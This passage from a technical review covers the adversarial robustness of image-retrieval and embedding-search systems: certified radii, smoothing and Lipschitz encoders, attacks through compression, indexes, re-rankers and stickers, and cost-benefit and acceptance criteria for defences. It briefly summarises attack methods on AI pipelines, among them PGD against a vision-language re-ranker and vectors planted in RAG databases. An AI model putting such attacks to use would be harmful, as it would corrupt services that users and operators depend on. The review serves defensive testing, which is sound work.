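$$\lVert f(q+r)-f(q)\rVert \le L\lVert r\rVert$$

for every query $q$ and perturbation $r$. Let $g$ be the distance to the nearest wrong candidate minus the distance to the nearest right one. By the half-gap rule, the top result stays correct while the embedding shift is below $g/2$, which the slope limit guarantees when

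$$\lVert r\rVert < \frac{g}{2L}.$$

For the armchair, $g$ is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. With $L=1$, every perturbation of Euclidean size below 0.15 is safe. With $L=4$, the limit is 0.0375.

A slightly longer calculation gives a larger radius. The query's embedding has to cross the plane halfway between a right candidate $p$ and a wrong one $n$, and its distance to that plane is

$$\frac{d(q,n)^2-d(q,p)^2}{2\lVert f(p)-f(n)\rVert}.$$

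If the two chairs' embeddings are 0.9 apart, this distance is 0.39/1.8 = 0.217, which is more than half the gap. By the triangle inequality, it can never be less than half. To certify a search, software computes this distance for every wrong candidate, each time using the right candidate that gives the largest value, and divides the smallest result by $L$.

### Linear metrics

The slope is easiest to control when the encoder is a single matrix $G$ applied to the pixel values. The squared distance between two pictures is then

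$$(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x'),\qquad M=G^\top G,$$

which is called a Mahalanobis distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, derived the exact smallest perturbation that reverses a triplet under such a distance. It has a closed formula, so their method, ARML, can train the matrix to make that perturbation larger.

On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale digits, nearest-neighbour classification with ARML misclassified 2.4% of clean test pictures. An ideal attacker able to change each picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.0 could raise this to 22.2%. Plain pixel distance gave 3.3% and 27.4%. LMNN, an older method that separates classes by a margin in distance, gave 3.2% and 99.9%. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) also makes the point that a margin between distances need not protect against small changes to the picture.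 It proposes a training term, which developers can add to triplet-based methods, to enlarge the safe region around each example.

A matrix applied to pixels can compare digits but is too simple to tell bird species apart. Developers could train a Mahalanobis distance on a deep encoder's embeddings, but the certificate would then cover only changes to the embedding, not to the image.

### RetrievalGuard: averaging over noise

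Ordinary deep encoders have no useful known limit on their slope. In RetrievalGuard, Wu and colleagues create one by replacing the embedding with its average over random noise:

$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noisy versions of a clean picture and of a slightly perturbed one are mostly the same pictures, and those contribute equally to both averages. With $\sigma=1$ and a perturbation of size 0.15, the two sets overlap by 94%, so the averages can differ by at most 0.12. In general, for embeddings of length 1,

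$$\lVert \bar f(x+r)-\bar f(x)\rVert \le 2\Big(2\Phi\Big(\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big)\le \frac{0.80}{\sigma}\lVert r\rVert,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Combining the first bound with the half-gap rule gives the certified radius

$$2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac12+\frac g8\Big).$$

The gap $g$ can't exceed 2, so the formula gives at most about $1.35\sigma$ for any encoder. The table applies it to the four noise levels that Wu and colleagues tested, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

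| Noise $\sigma$ | In brightness levels | Slope limit | Radius for a gap of 0.30 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 8.0 | 0.019 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 3.2 | 0.047 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.094 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 255 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.35 |

More noise can make an encoder safer, but it also hides the detail that separates one product from another, which shrinks the gap. At $\sigma=1$, the typical noise is as large as the whole brightness range.

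Nobody can compute the average exactly, so RetrievalGuard estimates it from $n$ noisy copies and subtracts an allowance for error from the measured gap. For an embedding of $k$ numbers and a failure probability $\alpha$, the allowance is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{8\ln\big(4(k+1)/\alpha\big)}{3n}}.$$

With $k=128$, $\alpha=0.01$ and 100,000 copies, the allowance is 0.068. Subtracting it reduces a measured gap of 0.30 to 0.232, which lowers the radius at $\sigma=1$ from 0.19 to 0.15. With 10,000 copies, the allowance rises to 0.215. Because of this difference, Wu and colleagues had to reject about 14% of correctly answered queries with 10,000 copies but only 4% with 100,000.

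They tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 product classes from SOP and plotted certified R@1 against the radius. Each curve starts at the smoothed encoder's clean R@1. Adding more noise lowers this starting value but lets the curve extend to a larger radius before it reaches zero. Training the encoder on noisy images raised certified R@1 at every noise level, and longer embeddings also helped.

Running time is a serious obstacle. Averaging 100,000 copies took about three minutes per picture on a Tesla P40 graphics card, too long for a shopper to wait. RetrievalGuard also averages the gallery embeddings, so encoding SOP's 60,000 test pictures would take about 125 days on that card.

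### Smoothed embeddings for few-shot recognition

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved the same slope limit of $0.80/\sigma$ for the related task of learning a new class from one or five examples. Their system averages the examples' embeddings into a prototype and gives each query the class of the nearest prototype.

The proof works for any fixed prototypes, so only the query needs averaging over noise. A retrieval service could likewise keep its ordinary gallery vectors, though the averaged queries might then lie farther from them. The method starts with 1,000 noisy copies and adds more only if the two nearest prototypes are too close to separate. It reached no decision on 1.2% to 3.8% of pictures across three datasets. For a small four-layer network, certifying a CUB picture took 0.04 seconds with 1,000 copies and 4.7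 seconds with 100,000.

The method's formula for the distance to the boundary mistakenly squares the distance between the prototypes in the denominator, and anyone reimplementing the method should remove the square. In the armchair example, the squared version gives 0.241 but the true distance is 0.217, so using it would certify perturbations that can change the result.

### Encoders with a built-in slope limit

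Another approach is to build the network from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a slope of at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews ten years of such designs. Their main advantage is speed, because a certificate takes one pass through the network with no random sampling.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to image similarity. They trained a slope-limited network on ImageNet to imitate DreamSim, a similarity model built from three large encoders, then fine-tuned it on human judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third. Stretching a short embedding to length 1 also stretches any shift in it. LipSim therefore adds a constant vector to lengthen the embeddings before shortening them to length 1, and gives no answer if an embedding is still too short after the addition.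 This never happened on the test set.

A larger training margin improved the certificates but slightly reduced clean accuracy. The table gives the percentage of human judgements that each version predicted correctly. The last three columns count only correct predictions with a certificate at the stated Euclidean radius.

| Training margin | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
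| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

DreamSim scored 96.2 on clean pictures, so the guarantee lowers the score by 11 to 13 points. Croce and colleagues question LipSim's practical value for this reason. One of their CLIP encoders, fine-tuned with FARE, scored 91.1 on clean pictures and 70.6 under an attack of Euclidean size 3, while LipSim scored 85.6 and 61.8. However, the CLIP encoder's robustness is not proven.

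LipSim also resists actual attacks better than its certificates guarantee. With a margin of 0.2, it has certificates for only 11.2% of cases at radius 0.42, but it got 82.9% right under a strong attack of size 0.5, so its true robustness could be anywhere between these figures. For retrieval, Ghazanfari and colleagues show example searches among 500 photographs but report no certified R@1.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since scaled slope-limited networks to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet classification by up to 8% at a radius of 1. To use such a network for retrieval instead, developers would have to retrain it with a metric loss or train it to imitate an existing encoder, as with LipSim.

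### Certifying a pretrained encoder

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify large public encoders without changing their weights. They put a small denoising network in front of the encoder and a correction network behind it, then average over noise. They also replace the general slope limit with a score for each picture,

$$S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb E\big[\cos\big(f(x+z),f(x)\big)\big]\Big),$$

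which is close to 1 when noise hardly affects the embedding. They prove that, while the expression in brackets is positive,

$$\cos\big(\bar f(x+r),f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(S(x))-\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)-1.$$

With $S=0.96$ and both the noise and the perturbation at 0.25, the similarity stays above 0.55. That allows a shift of up to 0.95 on the unit sphere, far more than is needed to change most rankings.

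Xia and colleagues report certificates for searches that use a COCO photograph to find its caption. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the top result was both correct and certified, using SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP-style encoders. Without smoothing, SigLIP 2's top result was correct in 67.7% of searches.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
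| 0.125 | 65.4 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

Certified accuracy was much higher on ImageNet classification. Xia and colleagues explain that many COCO captions mean nearly the same thing, so the closest wrong caption is often almost as near as the right one. A shop with many similar products has the same problem.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. At noise 0.25 and radius 0.5, none of the ImageNet photographs had a guaranteed similarity above 0.5. A caption normally needs a similarity well above 0.5 to stay ranked first, yet 16.0% of the COCO searches count as certified. The two tests used different photographs, so the discrepancy doesn't prove an error, but a developer should recompute the certificates before relying on them.

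### What a certified radius means per pixel

If an attacker changes each of a picture's $N$ values by $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has Euclidean size $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. A certificate of radius $\rho$ therefore covers every attack with a per-value budget below $\rho/\sqrt N$. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt N \approx 388$. RetrievalGuard's radius of 0.19 for a gap of 0.30 corresponds to a per-value budget of 0.19/388 = 0.00049, or about 0.12/255.

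| Certificate | Euclidean radius | Per-value budget |
|---|---|---|
| ARML on 28-by-28 digits | 1.0 | 9.1/255 |
| LipSim, smallest radius | 0.14 | 0.09/255 |
| LipSim, largest radius | 0.42 | 0.28/255 |
| SigLIP 2 with smoothing | 0.25 | 0.16/255 |
| RetrievalGuard's ceiling at $\sigma=1$ | 1.35 | 0.89/255 |

All rows except the first assume 224-by-224 colour images. Even the largest perturbation RetrievalGuard can guarantee against is below 1/255, the smallest budget in the place-recognition tests. Fine-tuned CLIP encoders keep most of their precision under attacks at 4/255, which is about 30 times the budget that a radius of 0.19 covers.

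The conversion is strict because it assumes the attacker changes every value. A radius of 0.19 also covers changing a single value by 48 levels, or about 2,300 values by one level each. As with attack budgets, testers need to check the units, because a radius stated for rescaled pixel values is less than a quarter as large in pixel units.

### Longer lists and changing galleries

Shoppers look at more than one result, but certifying a whole list is harder than certifying the top result. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) defines the radius within which the set of the top $k$ results stays the same. For a slope-limited encoder, this radius depends on the gap between the distances of results $k$ and $k+1$. If the tenth result is at distance 0.612 and the eleventh at 0.615, the half-gap rule with $L=1$ gives a radius of only 0.0015. The paper's own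 proof covers a different kind of search, in which the software adds a trigger pattern to pictures before a network scores them. The proof assumes that the pattern hardly changes a picture's scores unless that picture is very close to the query.

An operator worried about sellers altering their pictures needs a different guarantee. For text search, *RobustMask* (2025) calls a ranking certified if no limited attack can move a lower-ranked document into the top $K$. In image search, a listing at distance $D$ can't pass the result in place $K$, at distance $d_K$, if its perturbation is smaller than $(D-d_K)/L$. The factor of 2 disappears because only the listing's distance changes. The certificate covers only small changes to a given picture, so it doesn't protect against a seller who uploads an entirely different one.

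New listings can also invalidate old certificates, since a wrong candidate closer to the query shrinks the gap. With a slope-limited encoder, the service can recompute the certificate during each search with little extra computation. It must also find the true nearest candidates, but many large galleries use faster, approximate search that can miss them. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) develops search methods that stay correct when an attacker chooses queries in response to earlier answers. That guarantee covers the search index and does not limit how far a perturbation moves an embedding.

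None of these certificates covers a change whose Euclidean size exceeds the radius, even if it looks harmless. Rotating a photo by one degree or cropping its edge can change thousands of pixel values by many levels, which puts the result far outside the radius. Editing a picture of a rooster to add an extra toe does the same.

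## Deciding what carries over to a working service

Most robustness tests give a perturbed image straight to the encoder and compare its embedding with every vector in the gallery. A working service resizes the upload and usually compresses it, searches compressed vectors with an approximate index, often re-ranks the first results by another method, and applies rules about what users may see. Any of these steps can weaken an attack by accident, but an attacker may be able to prepare for them.

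*ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) came close to testing a whole service. It studied image attribution, which matches a picture found online to a trusted original even if someone has edited the picture. The gallery contained two million stock pictures and the originals from PSBattles, a collection of edited photographs. The attack used 50 PGD steps at 8/255 to push each edited picture's embedding away from its original's. It accounted for the resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, but not for the JPEG compression that the team applied to the finished picture or for the index, which searched compressed vectors. The table gives the percentage of edited pictures whose original ranked first or in the top 100.

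| Encoder | Clean, first | Clean, top 100 | Attacked, first | Attacked, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attribution encoder | 80.1 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARIA's training data, no attacks | 88.6 | 92.4 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| ARIA, trained at 4/255 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| ARIA, trained at 4/255 for binary codes | 87.5 | 92.8 | 76.4 | 86.5 |

ARIA trains the encoder with a contrastive loss on perturbed images. Two or three PGD steps per batch are enough, and they roughly double the training time. Most of ARIA's improvement over the earlier encoder on clean images comes from a larger training set, since an encoder trained on the same data without attacks scored 88.6.

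Platforms also use perceptual-hash matching to recognise known pictures after ordinary edits, for example in copyright checks and moderation. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that the learned representations used for this matching are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so these systems need robustness tests too.

### Resizing and compression

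JPEG compression at quality 90 did not usefully protect the undefended encoders, even though the attack was not designed to counter it. This agrees with an early result on classifiers. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small, single-step gradient perturbations but failed against larger ones, and concluded that compression alone cannot protect a system.

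Compression at quality 90 removes little detail, and stronger compression might have weakened the attack more. An attacker can prepare for compression, but *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that a perturbation prepared for one quality setting can fail at another. A tester should therefore use the service's real settings and a few nearby ones. An attack designed for compression might lower the ARIA encoder's 85.1, so that figure is an upper limit.

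Resizing can disrupt an attack more than mild compression does. Tolias and colleagues, who disguised a hidden photo as a picture of a flower, found that even two implementations of the same resizing method can give different embeddings. The perturbation consists largely of fine detail, which each implementation treats slightly differently. If a tester uses a different image library than the service, an attack may fail only because the two libraries resize differently.

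Preparing for unknown resizing takes the attacker little computing time. With a ResNet-18, a disguise for one known size and pooling method took 3.9 seconds to compute on one graphics card. Allowing for several sizes, blur and unknown pooling raised this to 40.6 seconds. In Li and colleagues' universal-perturbation tests, random resizing during the attack helped most when its range was moderate, so an attacker who can guess the service's input size has an advantage.

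A service can also change uploads deliberately to disrupt perturbations. Zhang and colleagues measured an average 14.1% loss of R@1 for this defence, using colour changes, flips, changes of perspective, compression, and blur. Compression alone would probably reduce R@1 less, but an attacker can prepare for it, as in Zhang and colleagues' hub tests.

### Vector compression and approximate search

Some services whiten their embeddings, which means rescaling them so that every direction varies about equally. Tolias and colleagues tested disguised pictures on a whitened system, though they had not designed the pictures for whitening. On the Paris landmarks, the hidden photos scored a mean average precision of 47.5 and the disguised pictures 47.3. When the system also reduced the pictures to 768 pixels, the scores were 48.0 and 42.9. Without whitening, the gap at that size was 0.8 points. Whitening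 and resizing together therefore weakened the attack more than either did alone, but most of its effect remained.

The index in the ARIA tests sorts vectors into 1,024 cells, searches only the cells nearest to the query, and stores each vector as a short code. It did not protect the undefended encoders either. An attacker who only wants a wrong result can push the query so far from its original position that small errors in the stored vectors make no difference. Those errors could matter more to a seller who wants to move a listing from fifth place to second, because that requires precise control over distances.

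Experiments on text search suggest that approximate indexes do not keep planted items out of the results. HNSW, a popular index type, links each new vector to its neighbours, so the order of insertion could make some items hard to reach. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) compared inserting the planted documents first, last, and after the index was in use. The attack's success rate varied by at most 0.15 percentage points.

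An approximate index may even help the attacker. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that such an index sometimes misses a legitimate passage but still returns a planted one very close to the query. The planted passage then has one fewer competitor. A tester can measure this effect by running the same attack against exact and approximate search.

An attacker who can write vectors directly into the database bypasses the image pipeline. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed vectors at the centre of a collection of text embeddings, a region that is nearly empty in real data. When the planted vectors made up about 1% of the collection, they filled roughly 30% of the top-ten search results. Placing them at the centres of separate clusters raised this to about 80%.

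The attacker could plant such vectors in a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings. Robust training does not protect against this, because the vector need not come from any real document or picture. An image service can prevent this by computing every stored vector itself from the picture.

### Re-ranking and second models

*Correlation Verification for Image Retrieval* (2022) describes the usual way to re-rank pictures of buildings and objects. Software finds distinctive details in the query and each candidate, matches them, and checks whether the matches fit a single change of viewpoint. A picture that resembles the query only in its embedding should fail this check.

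A re-ranker can only reorder the candidates it receives. Under attack, the earlier attribution encoder ranked the right original in its top 100 for 0.0% of the edited pictures, so even a perfect re-ranker would have found nothing. With the ARIA encoder, a perfect re-ranker could have raised the share of correct first results from 85.1% to at most 89.9%. Before relying on a re-ranker, a tester should measure recall within the number of candidates it will receive.

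Re-ranking is more promising against items that an attacker has promoted or planted, because the false item must pass a second check. But that check may also be easy to fool. In the attribution system, a comparator network classifies the query and its best match as the same picture, an edited version, or different pictures. A perturbation of 8/255 reduced the comparator's average precision from 96.4% to 0.6%. After adversarial training at 8/255, it scored 95.5% on clean pictures and 90.7% under attack. Li and colleagues attacked the encoder and the comparator separately, so it is unclear how well one perturbation could fool both.

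Tolias and colleagues fooled two networks with single disguised images by optimising each image for AlexNet and ResNet-18 together. On the Paris landmarks, searching with the disguised image instead of the hidden photo lowered precision by 5.5 points on AlexNet and 0.8 on ResNet-18. On VGG-16, which was not part of the optimisation, precision fell from 54.0 to 6.6. A second model can therefore stop an attacker who does not know about it, but it offers much less protection against one who includes it in the optimisation.

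Some assistants use a language model that can read images as the re-ranker. In the system that *MM-PoisonRAG* describes, the model judges whether each picture is relevant to the question, and the software sorts the pictures by the probability of "Yes". An attacker with access to the model can use PGD to raise that probability. Shereen and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on models that rate the relevance of document pages.

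### Business rules

A shop may hide out-of-stock products, limit the results to one category, remove duplicates or show only a few listings from each seller. The attribution and place-recognition tests don't apply such rules, so an operator has to measure the rules' effect on its own service.

A category filter can make an attack harder to notice without correcting the search. Suppose a perturbation moves the embedding of an armchair query into a region full of lamps. The filter removes the lamps, and the shopper sees the chairs closest to the displaced embedding. The page looks normal, but the right armchair may be missing. A tester who checks only the category of the results would count the filter as a successful defense.

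Per-seller limits reduce what one account can do, but an attacker can spread planted items over several accounts. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that defences against coordinated planting must go beyond checks at upload. A service can repeat its checks, such as scans for hubs, as the gallery grows.

A rule is also only as robust as the model it uses. Croce and colleagues tested a filter for explicit images that failed under attack when it used an ordinary CLIP encoder but mostly withstood attacks when it used a robust one.

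### Ordinary changes as a baseline

Rain, blur and bad cropping also make searches fail, and a service receives such images every day. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) compared about 50 kinds of image change on two encoders, Amazon Titan and OpenCLIP. For each kind, they added a changed copy of every picture to the gallery, searched with the originals, and counted results from the wrong category.

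The table shows some of the results for Titan on 20,000 pictures from March Networks, the team's industrial partner. A higher odds ratio means more wrong results. Only the order of the ratios is informative, because the searches with changed copies returned twice as many pictures as the baseline.

| Change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Adversarial noise, one step (FGSM) | 1.277 |
| Random crop | 1.236 |
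| Simulated weather | 1.216 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.202 |
| Adversarial noise, several steps (PGD) | 1.198 |
| Brightness | 1.049 |
| Contrast | 1.013 |
| Flip | 0.970 |

Weather and blur caused about as many failures as adversarial noise, but the adversarial tests were probably weak. Titan's weights are secret, so the team had to estimate the gradients. PGD normally does more damage than a single-step attack, but here it did less. The team also tried only one strength of each change and counted errors over a long result list instead of checking the first result. A white-box attack on the ranking would probably do far more harm than anything in the table.

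Even so, ordinary changes can matter more to a service because they are common. Suppose 5% of a security camera's pictures show heavy rain, and rain makes half of those searches fail. Rain then lowers overall R@1 by 2.5 points, while attacks on 0.1% of searches can lower it by at most 0.1 points. Fixing the rain problem first would do more good, unless failures under attack are much more harmful.

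### Printed patterns and stickers

An attacker in front of a camera cannot adjust individual pixel values. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) gives this as the reason most digital attacks on person re-identification do not carry over to the physical world. Physical attacks instead make strong, visible changes to a limited area, such as a piece of clothing.

*advPattern* (2019) tested printed clothing patterns against systems that match people across cameras. The patterns make the encoder produce less similar encodings for pictures of the wearer from different cameras. They reduced the share of searches that ranked the wearer first from 87.9% to 27.1%. When the patterns were designed to imitate another person, the system ranked that person first in 47.1% of cases. Because the encoders are from 2019, these results show that such attacks can work but don't predict how well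 they would work against a current system.

An attacker may not need a special pattern. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary stickers and chose only their position and angle. They needed only the scores the model returned, not its weights. Cameras and printers distort colours but hardly affect a sticker's position. In the most successful physical test, on face recognition, the attack worked in 98.46% of video frames while the person moved their head. They also extended the method to image retrieval.

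Stickers and patterns exceed the small pixel budgets used in adversarial training, and Kira and colleagues exclude them from their tests. A good result at a budget of 4/255 is therefore not evidence that a model resists them. An operator whose cameras film people, products or streets should print some attacks and film them from several distances and in different light.

### Attacks on a moving robot

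Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, measured how far a wrong match puts a robot from its true position. They perturbed 3,876 street photographs from Oxford with one gradient step against the MixVPR model, then tested three other models on them. They counted a match as correct if it was within three metres.

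| Model | R@1, clean | R@1, attacked | Mean error, clean | Mean error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 86.2 | 24.5 | 2.9 m | 353.5 m |
| AP-GeM | 71.1 | 60.2 | 50.8 m | 118.0 m |
| NetVLAD | 68.0 | 45.6 | 103.6 m | 338.6 m |
| SALAD | 84.8 | 67.9 | 1.8 m | 2.4 m |

The attack transferred only partly. SALAD, which builds on DINOv2, lost 17 points of R@1, but its mean error grew by only 0.6 metres because most of the wrong matches were close to the right place. That increase might not matter for a robot that only needs to identify its street. For MixVPR, a simple check that the estimated position has not jumped hundreds of metres since the last picture could reject many of the false matches, though an attacker could respond by moving the estimate gradually.

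In other tests, Malone and colleagues changed the features after the model had computed them. An attacker would need access to the robot's software to do this, so the results are little evidence of what objects placed in the street could do. Random values did little harm. Values copied from the stored map did much more harm, especially in an office with many similar corridors, and errors rose sharply once the attack changed about half of the values.

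### Detecting perturbed images

A detector could reject suspicious pictures before they affect the results. Existing detectors use properties such as contrast, entropy or the statistics of a network's filters. Malone and colleagues simulated detectors of different quality, rather than building one, to find out how good a detector would have to be.

In the simulation, a robot could travel at two speeds. An attacker altered 10% of its pictures at the safer speed and 70% at the other. Which of the two was safer changed along the route, and the robot received no notice of the change. After ten alarms, the robot tried each speed for ten pictures and kept the one with fewer alarms. It also ignored its position estimate whenever the detector raised an alarm.

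A detector that caught 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of clean pictures roughly halved the mean error. For SALAD, the error fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres in the office and from 0.65 to 0.38 metres on a university campus. A detector no better than chance did not consistently help. Even good detectors left the largest errors almost unchanged.

These requirements are too low for most services because attacks were so frequent in the simulation. At a fixed speed, the attacker altered about 40% of the pictures, so two thirds of the 75% detector's alarms would be correct. If attackers perturb 0.1% of a shop's queries, the same detector raises about 250,500 alarms per million queries, and only 750 of them are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 25% to 0.075%. A shop also has no equivalent of changing speed to escape the attacker.

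The embedding may provide a warning of failures. Across the kinds of change that De Silva and colleagues tested, the distance between the original and changed embeddings hardly predicted the number of failures. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an embedding is given the spread of the data in each direction, had a correlation of 0.67 with that number. Because this correlation is across kinds of change rather than individual pictures, an operator would still have to check whether the Mahalanobis distance can identify single attacks.

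### Estimating how often attacks happen

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on the share of searches that attackers perturb. Researchers' tests on live services cannot measure this share, because they show that an attack was possible but not whether anyone else was using it. These tests include the attacks on Bing and SnapShop in 2021 and one on Google Images that the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes as effective.

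An operator can start estimating the attack rate from confirmed cases in its own logs, complaints and reviews of suspicious listings. This gives a lower limit because successful attacks can go unnoticed, so working out the decision for a range of attack rates is safer than relying on one estimate.

### When a defence pays for itself

Let $p$ be the share of queries that attackers perturb, $c$ the points of clean R@1 that a defence loses and $g$ the points of attacked R@1 that it gains. If an error under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the defence pays when

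$$p\,k\,g > (1-p)\,c.$$

Averaged over the four test sets of Kira and colleagues, fine-tuning SuperVLAD with ARAFT lowered clean R@1 from 84.2 to 71.9 and raised attacked R@1 at 2/255 from 0 to 46.1. So $c$ is 12.3 and $g$ is 46.1. If all errors cost the same, the defence pays only when attackers perturb more than

$$\frac{12.3}{12.3+46.1} = 21\%$$

of the queries. At an attack rate of 0.1%, an error under attack must cost about 270 times as much as an ordinary one.

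The average hides large differences between the test sets:

| Test set | Clean points lost | Attacked points gained | Attack rate needed if all errors cost the same | Cost ratio needed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 1.6 | 76.4 | 2% | 21 |
| MSLS | 9.4 | 38.0 | 20% | 250 |
| SPED | 21.1 | 45.1 | 32% | 470 |
| Nordland | 17.0 | 24.7 | 41% | 690 |

The defence could be much easier to justify for a robot in conditions like those of Pitts30k than for one on a railway line that looks different in every season. Kira and colleagues advise measuring how much the defence lowers accuracy on unattacked images from the place where the system will work.

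The required attack rate also depends on the strength of the attack. At 4/255, the average gain is only 22.8 points and the required rate rises to 35%. A weak attack can reduce the benefit too, because the undefended encoder still retrieves many correct matches. SALAD's R@1 was still 67.9 under the transferred attack, so a defence that lowered its clean R@1 to around 70 could have gained almost nothing. The 21% figure therefore applies to attackers who have the encoder's weights.

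Image attribution is a more favourable case for adversarial training. Compared with the same training without attacks, training ARIA at 4/255 lowered clean R@1 from 97.8 to 96.4 and raised attacked R@1 from 1.3 to 83.0 on originals with only ordinary distortions. It therefore raises average R@1 once attackers perturb more than about 1.7% of the queries. On edited pictures, it raised both clean and attacked R@1, so it helps at any attack rate. Robustness seems easier to achieve when recognising a copy of a particular picture than when telling similar places apart.

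An operator could also keep the original encoder and use the robust one only when a detector raises an alarm. With the simulated detector that catches 75% of attacks and flags 25% of clean pictures, SuperVLAD's average clean loss would fall to about 3.1 points and its gain would fall to 34.6. The required attack rate would drop from 21% to 8%. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the encoder's and that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. The service would also have to store two vectors for every gallery picture.

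### Acceptance checklist

An operator can accept a system for service when all of the following are true:

1. The tester attacked the whole path, from a file that the service accepts to the results that a user sees, and recorded how much of the effect survived each stage.
2. The attack allowed for the service's own resizing code and compression settings, as well as a few nearby settings.
3. The tester ran the same searches with random noise of equal size and with ordinary changes such as blur, cropping and bad weather.
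4. Recall at the depth where re-ranking begins is acceptable under attack, and the tester attacked the re-ranker both alone and together with the encoder.
5. Exact and approximate search give similar results for attacked queries and planted items.
6. The service computes every stored vector itself, and it scans the gallery for planted items regularly as well as at upload.
7. If the system uses cameras, the tester printed patterns or placed stickers and filmed them under realistic conditions.
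8. Any detector has an acceptable number of false alarms at the expected attack rate, and the tester tried to evade it.
9. The clean cost is within a limit that the operator set beforehand, in every important condition and not only on average.
10. The operator has written down the assumed attack rate and the cost of each kind of error, and the defence pays over the plausible range of both.
11. The operator will repeat the tests after any change to the encoder, image library, index, re-ranker or display rules, and can return to the previous version if they fail.
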